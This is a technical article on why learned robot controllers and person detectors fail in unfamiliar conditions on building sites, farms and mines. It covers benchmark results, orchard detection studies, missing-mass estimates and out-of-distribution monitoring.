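The gain depends on the expert being able to undo mistakes. If one wrong action can spoil the rest of the run, as when a mower rolls down a bank or hits someone, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also requires a half-trained policy to control the machine and make mistakes, which is more acceptable in a game than near a work crew. The expert can take over part of the time in early rounds, which reduces the danger, but the data then include fewer of the states that mistakes lead to.

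### When the world responds differently

Corrections made on dry ground don't prepare a policy for mud, because mud changes the effect of the policy's commands. A heavier load does too, whereas dusk or a dirty lens changes what the policy observes.

Braking shows the difference. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, calculates the stopping distance of a warehouse robot from its speed v, its reaction delay τ and its braking deceleration b. Leaving out the safety margin that Or adds, the distance is

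d = vτ + v²/(2b)

Suppose a robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, and its policy learned from demonstrations to start braking one metre from a person. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop. On a slippery floor that halves the deceleration, it needs 1.2 metres and hits the person, although the camera worked and the policy produced the action the expert would have taken on a dry floor.

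If the floor becomes slippery, a policy that uses only the current image cannot detect the change until something looks different. A policy that also receives recent images and joint positions could detect that the robot is moving farther than usual after each command. Whether it then brakes earlier depends on whether its training included slippery floors.

### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

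Researchers have measured how vision-language-action models perform under changes of both kinds, mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. A typical task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in where the objects start.

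In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including variants of the same model, under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates of three of the models.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
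| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

The low scores in the starting-pose tests are consistent with compounding errors, since an arm in an unusual pose begins in a state that the demonstrations did not cover. The camera results are harder to apply to a workplace because some tests turned the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, as a knock might, but others moved it up to 75 degrees around the scene.

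Some models did well under changed lighting because a second camera on the robot's wrist still gave them a steady close-up view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three of these models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. The success rates of OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which had only the main camera, fell by about 50 to 72 percentage points when the lighting changed.

Building sites rarely change in just one way. When Fei and colleagues applied two changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the two separate effects would predict if they were independent. Tests of single changes may therefore overestimate how well a controller would perform on a site.

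In *LIBERO-PRO*, which focuses on memorised positions, Zhou and colleagues moved the target object progressively farther from its usual place. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while the newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes until about 0.4. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

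*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% under normal conditions to 40–63% under disturbance. Models that scored the same under normal conditions could differ under disturbance. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both started at 95%, but one fell to 57% and the other to 50%.

Chen and colleagues also distinguished sensing faults from faults in carrying out commands and changes in how objects move. On average, the models kept 33% of their normal success rate when something blocked the camera's view, 48% when commands arrived late, and 70% when objects moved differently. These results don't establish that changed physics is a smaller problem, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of, for example, a delay and a blocked view. The tests also used a simulated tabletop, which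 has no conditions comparable to a loaded vehicle on mud.

Developers can repair some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional runs with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with changed viewpoints, but only from 22% to 30% with changed starting poses. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to what the robot observes rather than in fixed room coordinates. That model succeeded in 70% of runs with changed viewpoints and 66% with changed starting poses, which were still its two weakest categories.

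### Robots in homes they had not seen

Recent tests in real buildings show that such robots can be useful in new places, though the benchmark results might suggest otherwise. In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 policy in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, using objects absent from the data for those tasks. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring in advance, gave no credit for partial success and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure.

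Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An otherwise identical policy without prior training on Figure's large collection of videos of human behaviour succeeded in only 9%, so most of the robot's success depended on that broad training data. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

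Physical Intelligence has had similar success. Ai and colleagues report that the company's π0.7 model follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. It also folded T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included* gives a success rate of 80%, which matched that of skilled human operators on their first attempts at controlling the same robot remotely.

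These results are compatible with the collapses in simulation. The models in the LIBERO tests had been adapted to a narrow set of tasks, which seems to be much of the problem. *SimVLA* (2026) compared two approaches in a mock kitchen, a pantry and a real home. A policy that its developers had fine-tuned got substantially worse in unfamiliar conditions, while SimVLA, which learned in simulation, held up well.

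Even so, a robot that fails at 44% of its chores is far from ready to work unattended. In that figure, a badly folded towel also counts the same as an intervention to protect someone. Companies that use these models commercially still adapt them and keep people available to intervene. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service for training the company's models further on customers' own data, and a customer that uses the models to pack orders still has a remote intervention team.

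### Stopping, repeating and pressing on

What a robot does when it fails matters more to someone standing next to it than its success rate, which doesn't capture this behavior. One common failure is getting stuck. Suppose a policy has no memory and always gives the same output for the same image. If that output is a push against a crate that won't move, the next image will be the same, so the robot will push again and keep pushing until something else changes the scene. If the output is close to zero, the robot freezes instead.

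Ross and colleagues also saw this in Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one, and the policy trained on them often left Mario stuck there. With DAgger, the policy eventually learned to get free because the new data included those positions. Freezing is often the least dangerous way for a robot to fail, though some machines cannot stop safely.

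A robot that keeps going is harder to deal with than one that stops. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. The arm picked up a can of soup when they put one there instead, and it went to the old location when they moved the bottle slightly. The policy had apparently linked the scene to a memorised movement, and nothing in the system checked whether the object was there. These results give no reason to expect that the arm would have stopped if a worker's hand had been in that place.

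A warehouse example from Or shows how such a failure could pass through several safeguards. An out-of-date map shows a clear aisle, so the policy plans a shortcut through it. A filter for harmful instructions passes the command "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. The robot drives into the blocked aisle, and no component reports a fault.

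Learned robot controllers can ignore their instructions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, the controller OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on one group of tasks, though much worse on longer ones. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same movements from a string of random letters as from the proper instruction.

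Words do affect these models. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, adding distracting content to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.4% of its normal level, while several other models kept more than 60%. Newer models respond to instructions much better, but the wording can still determine whether they succeed. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, π0.7 at first succeeded in only 5% of attempts to use an air fryer, then in 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving the instructions.

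A worker shouting a warning has no time to try different wordings, so a spoken "stop" that the robot's policy treats as just another instruction is a poor substitute for a button that stops the robot directly.

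## Why do building sites, farms and mines make these failures more likely?

Most changes at a building site, farm or mine are ordinary on their own, but they combine in so many ways that a developer's data will lack many of the combinations.

### How often the next situation is new

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) counts the possible situations by multiplying the number of values each factor can take. Five factors with ten values each (say lighting, ground surface, posture, what hides the person and what they carry) give 100,000 combinations. A robot cell with constant lighting, a flat floor and one entrance might have 20.

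Let pᵢ be the probability that an observation is of kind i. After n independent observations, the chance that kind i has not yet appeared is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The next observation is of a new kind if it belongs to some kind i that has not appeared, and the average chance of this is

Uₙ = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen kinds the missing mass, and Uₙ is its expected value. If the robot cell's 20 kinds are equally likely, then after 1,000 observations Uₙ is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. With 100,000 equally likely kinds and 100,000 observations, Uₙ is (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the developer can expect more than a third of what the machine meets to be of kinds missing from the data. Reducing Uₙ to 1% takes about 460,000 observations.

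In real workplaces, some situations are more common than others. The last row of the table describes a workplace where 20 common kinds of situation make up half of all observations and a million rare kinds make up the other half.

| Kinds of situation | Unseen after 1,000 observations | After 100,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, equally likely | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 100,000, equally likely | 99.0% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
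| 20 common and 1,000,000 rare | 50.0% | 47.6% | 30.3% |

In the last case, the first thousand observations cover nearly all the common kinds, and the next 999,000 remove less than half of what remains.

Nobody knows the probabilities pᵢ on a real site, but the missing mass can be estimated without them. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after working on it with Alan Turing, is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations. It works because the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the formula for Uₙ with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n. In the case with 100,000 kinds and 100,000 observations, about 36,800 kinds appear exactly once, which again gives 37%.

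A site manager could apply this estimate to a log of unusual events around machines. If 120 of the log's 1,000 entries are the only ones of their kind, the next event has about a 12% chance of being a new kind. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n, where n is the number of entries, so the typical error for this log is at most about 2.5 percentage points.

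These calculations assume that the observations are independent and that the probabilities stay the same. Ten thousand video frames of one worker are closer to one observation than to ten thousand. A log from the weeks of excavation is also little help in estimating the probabilities for the weeks of roofing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) makes similar assumptions in the basic version of its method, which gives an upper bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure. The paper notes that no useful bound can be set before looking at data, because rare kinds of failure could always be numerous enough to keep that chance near 1.

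The result also depends on what counts as a kind of situation. Pal and colleagues studied data from motion sensors worn by people during everyday activities. They counted 14 kinds when they divided the data by activity alone, 44 when they also distinguished the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability was in kinds with fewer than five examples. The share was about the same in a set of 275 hospital admissions. Neither result is about machines, and a fine enough division will make almost any dataset look sparse.

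A new kind of situation does not have to cause a failure, either. A detector that has learned from people kneeling in sunshine and people standing in rain may well find someone kneeling in rain. Pal and colleagues express this by splitting the overall accuracy A into two parts:

A = (1 − B)A₁ + BA₂

Suppose a learned system has too few training examples for 37% of the situations it encounters, and is 99% accurate in the rest. If it is 90% accurate in the situations with too few examples, its overall accuracy is about 96%, but if it is only 60% accurate in them, overall accuracy drops to about 85%. Much of the disagreement about learned systems in unstructured places is about how accurate they are in these poorly covered situations.

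### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the usual process of driving, finding failures and fixing them can fail because of rare events. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes two hypothetical cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. After a billion miles of testing, each has met about 1,000.

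The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car can meet 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so the same testing reveals only about 1% of them. Even if the testers fix every kind they see, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. The formula for Uₙ gives the same result: after 1,000 surprises, the unseen share is about 0.004% for the first car and 99% for the second.

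Before the fixes, both cars have the same failure rate, so the developers cannot tell from the rate alone which car they have. They would have to check whether the same failures recur. If nearly every failure is new, many others probably remain.

A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the probability. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide, and in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he wrote only that such a tail "could" make acceptable safety unattainable by this process. His second example also assumes that each fix repairs only one kind of surprise. Retraining a detector on one worker half-hidden by a tarpaulin may also help it find workers behind netting or plastic sheets, and the 1,000 fixes would then achieve more than his figures suggest. He accepts that developers can generalise from what they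 observe to whole classes of unusual situations.

Koopman still thinks, as he did eight years earlier, that there are too many edge cases to train on them all. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) proposes that remote human assistants handle the rest. But in one of its examples, a robotaxi in Austin wrongly passed a stopped school bus, which Koopman attributes to the remote assistant.

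The argument probably applies more strongly to work machines than to cars. Roads have standard signs, lanes and crossings, but two building sites may have little in common. A fleet of loaders also rarely gathers as much experience as a fleet of cars.

Rare cases cause problems even when the training data include them. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), learning methods tend to reach a low overall error rate by reducing errors on common cases, even when this increases errors on rare ones.

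### Layouts, weather and dirty sensors

On a building site, a route that was open yesterday may have a trench across it today, and in an open-pit mine the haul roads move as the pit grows. A policy can depend heavily on the layout it was trained in. The National Academies committee describes a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily outperformed the learned controller. This is an extreme case, because the drone was trained for speed on one course, but the failure resembles that of the robot arm that kept reaching for the bottle's old position.

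Rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust storms can make camera images ambiguous, especially for distant objects. They can also produce images that are clear enough but unlike the training data. More training images help with the second problem, but they cannot help a camera detect a worker completely hidden by dust. Another type of sensor might still detect the worker.

A change in weather can also cause failures if a model has learned to rely on the background. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow as evidence of a bear. If a person detector had learned to associate people with bare ground, the first snowfall could make it miss more people everywhere on the site at once.

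Dirt on a sensor, unlike bad weather, stays in the same place in every image. A splash of mud on the loader's rear camera may hide the same part of the view until someone wipes it off. A thin film of dust leaves the whole scene visible but reduces the contrast. In experiments that Koopman summarised in 2018, engineers degraded the images given to a neural network and found that defocus and haze caused significant problems. These artificial effects only approximate real dirt, which is uneven and builds up over hours.

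On farms, the trees look different from season to season. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* that when leaves fall, the places where a person can be out of sight also change. Wind makes it harder for systems that use motion to find people, because the background moves too.

Farms may make people easier to detect in one respect. The background is mostly green and brown, so Pezzementi and colleagues expect clothing to stand out by colour more often than on a street.

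### Vegetation and the people in it

Autonomous tractors from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) covered more than 2,400 kilometres in a citrus orchard years before the current generation of detectors. According to NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, a key limitation was detecting people who were partly hidden by branches and weeds, or who were lying down or in other unusual positions.

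A tractor cannot stop for every obstacle, because it often has to push through branches and drive over weeds. Pezzementi and colleagues point out that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, cannot by itself distinguish a person from some plants that the tractor should drive over. The tractor therefore has to recognise people, and that ability depends on training.

Researchers tested detectors on video from an orange grove and an apple orchard to measure how much vegetation and other obstructions affect the detection of people. They scored each detector by its average detection rate, which is roughly the percentage of people found. The rate is averaged over several requirements for how accurately the box drawn around a person must fit, and over false-alarm rates from one per thousand images to one per ten images. The researchers' own detector scored 67.3 when more than 70% of a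 person was visible, 47.2 when 30% to 70% was visible, and 16.8 when less than 30% was visible. Humans also find people in the last group hard to identify in a single image.

Conditions can differ even between neighbouring rows on the same farm. In the orange grove, the gaps between rows were alternately level strips with few weeds and muddy drainage channels a metre deep, where tall weeds hid more of a person. A developer who recorded only the level strips would have no data from the channels, which made up half of the gaps.

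People also change their habits around a machine. Pezzementi and colleagues observe that workers do not always keep away from automated tractors, though they generally should. A crew that has watched a loader stop for people for months may start walking closer behind it. If the developers recorded their training video while everyone kept well back, the video will show few people at close range, where the edge of the image often cuts off part of the body.

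This kind of shift is hard to deal with because the machine's good performance helps cause it, and it starts only after deployment. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Trends in Robotics Research in Occupational Safety and Health* (Liang and Cheng, 2023) reviewed 137 publications from 2012 to 2022 and named farming, mining and construction robots among the areas that needed more research.

### What happens when a detector changes orchards

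Researchers collected the NREC dataset's 76,662 labelled images of people between 2013 and 2015 in a Florida orange grove and a Pennsylvania apple orchard. They trained the same detector on different sets of images and tested each version on both crops to measure how much worse a detector performs when it moves from one farm to another.

| Training images | Score among oranges | Score among apples |
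|---|---|---|
| Oranges only | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| Apples only | 41.9 | 61.1 |
| Both | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Both, plus city streets | 56.5 | 62.9 |

In the apple orchard, the detector trained on oranges scored 17.7 points lower than the one trained on apples. In the orange orchard, the apple-trained detector scored 10.1 points lower than the orange-trained one. Both places have rows of fruit trees, so losses this large suggest that "suitable for orchards" is too vague a description of a detector.

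The two sites differed in terrain as well as crop, with one flat and the other hilly. The researchers also used a tractor in Florida and a pickup truck in Pennsylvania, with the camera at slightly different heights and angles. The results therefore measure the combined effect of changing sites, which is what a buyer would experience. The full dataset includes only eleven people, so it provides little evidence about variation between workers.

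Training on both crops gave better results in each orchard than training on that orchard alone. Adding pictures of city streets made the orchard scores slightly worse, while adding orchard pictures improved a detector meant for streets. Pezzementi and colleagues suggest that the orchard images may contain more variety, but warn that the pattern may be specific to these datasets and methods.

The NREC group also tested three methods developed for urban pedestrians. These scored 54.6, 44.2 and 9.0 overall, compared with 59.4 for the group's own method. The researchers had retrained all three on the orchard images, so the results don't show that detectors trained in cities fail on farms, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of this. The design of the methods transferred poorly, including settings chosen for upright people in streets. A detector trained only on street images might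 have done even worse.

The detectors in this study are now old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current products perform. Newer off-road research does not replace the comparison, because much of it is about terrain rather than people. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the field's main goals as finding roads and judging which terrain a vehicle can cross, and lists an earlier off-road dataset of about 7,500 images as having no extreme weather. *DesertFormer* (2026) notes that most public datasets for labelling images pixel by pixel still show urban driving, and adds 4,176 images of desert terrain. *OT-Drive* (2026) treats finding drivable ground in out-of-distribution off-road scenes as a separate research problem.

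Models lose accuracy between sites in medicine as well as in farming. The National Academies committee reports that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners become less accurate on images from other machines. Two building sites differ from each other much more than two hospital scanners do.

### Restricting the environment or widening the data

The people running a site can reduce these failures by restricting what the machine encounters, or developers can train it on a wider range of situations. The choice reflects a difference between two engineering cultures, which was the subject of the National Academies committee's first finding. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports the explanation given by George Pappas, the committee's chair, that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a required level of safety, whereas machine-learning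 researchers try to build a model that works in every environment.

The two groups also measure success differently, with machine-learning researchers looking mostly at average accuracy and safety engineers at the worst case. The National Academies committee contrasts 97% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly require. The figures are not directly comparable, because ImageNet accuracy is measured per image, while safety standards often use dangerous failures per hour. Still, the committee is surely right that better training alone will not close a gap of that size.

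Restricting the conditions in which a machine operates reduces the number of kinds of situation it encounters. In the example with five factors, suppose a contractor runs the machine only in daylight and on one type of surface. Two factors then have a single value each, so the 100,000 combinations fall to 1,000. After 10,000 observations, the unseen share is about 0.005%, compared with about 90% without the restrictions. Keeping people out altogether protects workers further, because a detector's failure to find a person then matters only if someone gets in.

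But someone has to enforce the restrictions, and NREC notes that fields generally have minimal access controls. A farmer may be able to keep pickers out of the rows where a tractor is mowing, but a contractor can hardly keep workers away from a loader that is delivering their bricks. Restrictions also remove some of the reason for using machine learning, which developers adopt partly because it can cope with what the committee calls "open worlds", places that nobody has fully mapped.

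Adding more varied training data works best when developers choose the extra pictures deliberately. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, said at the same webinar as Pappas that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business and have little connection with where the system will be used. He advised collecting data that cover the real environment. The orchard results support this advice, since pictures from a second orchard helped but street pictures did not.

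The National Academies committee proposes that developers divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as reversing at dusk with people on foot nearby. They would then set a required accuracy for each scenario and collect enough data to reach it, while a separate team gathers the test data. With a requirement for each scenario, developers could not accept poor accuracy in a rare but dangerous one in exchange for a better average. However, the list would include only scenarios that somebody had thought of, so Koopman's argument about surprises still applies.

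Restriction protects workers more dependably than wider data wherever a site can enforce it, because its benefit does not depend on how well the detector generalises. Wider data are most useful for conditions that the work cannot avoid.

### What broad pretraining has and has not repaired

Pretraining on huge, varied collections of images, text or video has changed this balance, mainly by raising A₂, the accuracy in situations that the developer's own data barely cover. The clearest evidence comes from Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes, where an otherwise identical policy without the broad pretraining mostly failed.

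Local data still matter. All the leading detectors in the orchard study were first trained on ImageNet or a similarly large dataset, and the NREC researchers found that further training on orchard images improved results significantly. Pretraining datasets are much larger now, but companies that sell robot policies still adapt them to each customer's task.

Pretraining has also made a model's limits harder to state. Foundation models are large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. In its review of knowledge up to the end of 2024, the National Academies committee observed that these models have a much broader scope than earlier systems, but that the range of environments they can handle is harder to describe. The committee also considered it virtually impossible to trace such a model's errors back to its training data. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but a site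 manager cannot tell from a higher success rate which conditions the training covered.

Pretraining also does not remove the causes outside the model. Mud still covers the lens, and workers may still start walking closer to a machine once they have learned to trust it. A pretrained detector may cope better with the resulting images, as long as enough of the worker remains visible.

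## Can a machine recognise that a situation is unfamiliar?

A machine can recognise some unfamiliar situations, especially when the whole image differs from its training data, as it may in thick fog. It is much less reliable when an ordinary scene contains one unusual detail, such as a kneeling worker. An out-of-distribution detector must also raise few enough false alarms for the machine to remain useful.

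### Why confidence is a poor guide

The obvious warning sign would be low confidence. A classifier calculates a number fₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ)

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. It depends only on the differences between the logits, so an input that resembles none of the classes can still get a high probability for one of them.

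Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common type of network, confidence can approach 100% as the input moves away from the data. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within a region, each logit is a linear function of the input, fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ.
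2. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so from some point on, αx stays in a single region.
3. In that region, the gap between the logits of classes k and r is α(vₖ − vᵣ)·x + (aₖ − aᵣ). Unless two classes have identical v, the gap between the top class and every other class grows with α for almost every x.
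4. As the gaps grow, the softmax gives the top class a probability that approaches 1.

With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, for example, confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. Discarding low-confidence answers does not catch such inputs. The result depends on the architecture, though. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far enough from those examples.

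The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how large α can grow. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested real networks. One network, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on test images of the same ten kinds, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to give low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But its confidence on photographs of other everyday objects was still 76%. A worker kneeling at dusk looks far more like the training images than noise does, so this training may not help much on a building site.

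A further problem with person detectors is that they produce no confidence score for a worker if the network proposes no box for them.

### Four ways to score an input

Researchers have proposed many other scores, most of which use either the logits or the network's internal features. These are four of the main ones.

| Score | Formula | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | maxₖ pₖ | Low value |
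| Energy score | log Σₖ exp(fₖ) | Low value |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) | High value |
| Ensemble disagreement | (1/M) Σₘ ‖qₘ‖² − ‖q̄‖² | High value |

The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as their differences. Logits of 12 and 10 give a maximum probability of 88%, and so do logits of 2 and 0, but the energy scores are 12.1 and 2.1. The lower score indicates that the input matched neither class strongly.

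The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features z are from the average features μₖ of each class. It uses the matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary in the training data, to give more weight to deviations in directions where training images hardly differ.

An ensemble consists of several networks with the same design but different random starting values. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) used five networks to estimate the distance and direction of an obstacle. Disagreement between the networks can be measured as the variance of their estimates. If five networks put a person at 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 metres, the variance is 0.004 m². If they put the person at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 metres, it is 2 m², although the average is still 4 metres.

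### How well the scores work

The usual overall measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen familiar input a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Another common measure is FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% detection. If unfamiliar inputs count as positives, this is the false alarm rate on familiar inputs when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Many papers, including *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), count familiar inputs as positives instead. The threshold then accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. These are missed warnings rather than false alarms, so a buyer needs to check which convention a supplier uses.

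Across 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits missed, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images when set to flag 5% of familiar ones (a measure called FPR@95). They attribute this to the fact that logits measure uncertainty about which known class fits best, and an image can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. Feature distances have a different weakness, because training does not push a network to learn features that its task does not need. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped.

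Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and broader pretraining help, but the improvement is slow. They used the features of a very large pretrained model to train a classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this information, which no real OOD detector has, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test.

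They also argue that ensembles have a built-in limit, because training on more familiar data reduces the uncertainty about the networks' parameters and so makes their predictions differ less, even on unfamiliar inputs. Their experiment used a related statistical method rather than an ensemble, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

For many changes, Li and colleagues would prefer a model that still classifies correctly to one that flags the input as unfamiliar. This is surely right for kneeling workers, whom a loader should detect like anyone else. But improving a model's ability to flag new things can make it less accurate on familiar things that have changed. When the researchers trained a network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers, it became better at detecting most new classes but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on altered images of known classes.

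### One unfamiliar frame in 10,000

Even a much better OOD detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 frames, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false ones. The probability that an alarm is true is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.19%

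At ten frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. To have only one false alarm for each true one, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. If the OOD detector had the 5% rate and also missed 60% of unfamiliar frames, as in the tests by Li and colleagues, there would be about 1,250 false alarms for each true one.

Successive frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well. This limits the benefit of requiring three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, that rule would cut false alarms to about 1.25 per 10,000 frames, and the OOD detector would still catch 86% of unfamiliar moments.

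Unfamiliar frames may also be far more common on a building site. If one frame in ten is unfamiliar, 68% of the alarms are correct, but the OOD detector flags 14% of all frames. A loader that stopped for every flagged frame would get little work done, and many of the stops would be unnecessary because the person detector was still working.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should find the model's errors, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x):

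D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A classifier can misclassify some familiar images and still classify some unfamiliar ones correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. An out-of-distribution detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

The researchers also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known labels to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In at least half of the tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of known classes.

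A monitor can look for signs of error inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that normally support it are absent, even if the image looks valid and the prediction has a high confidence score.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defends OOD detection as one of several complementary checks. The researchers tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in simulated landing images. The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain. The OOD monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edge detail with those of the training images. The model-scope monitor compared the network's internal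 features with those from correct detections in training.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates, and the other figures are percentages of all 2,212 images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
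| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and each caught many that the others missed. But they rejected 41% of all images, and the error rate among the images they accepted was only slightly lower than among all images. The OOD monitor by itself did little better than rejecting images at random.

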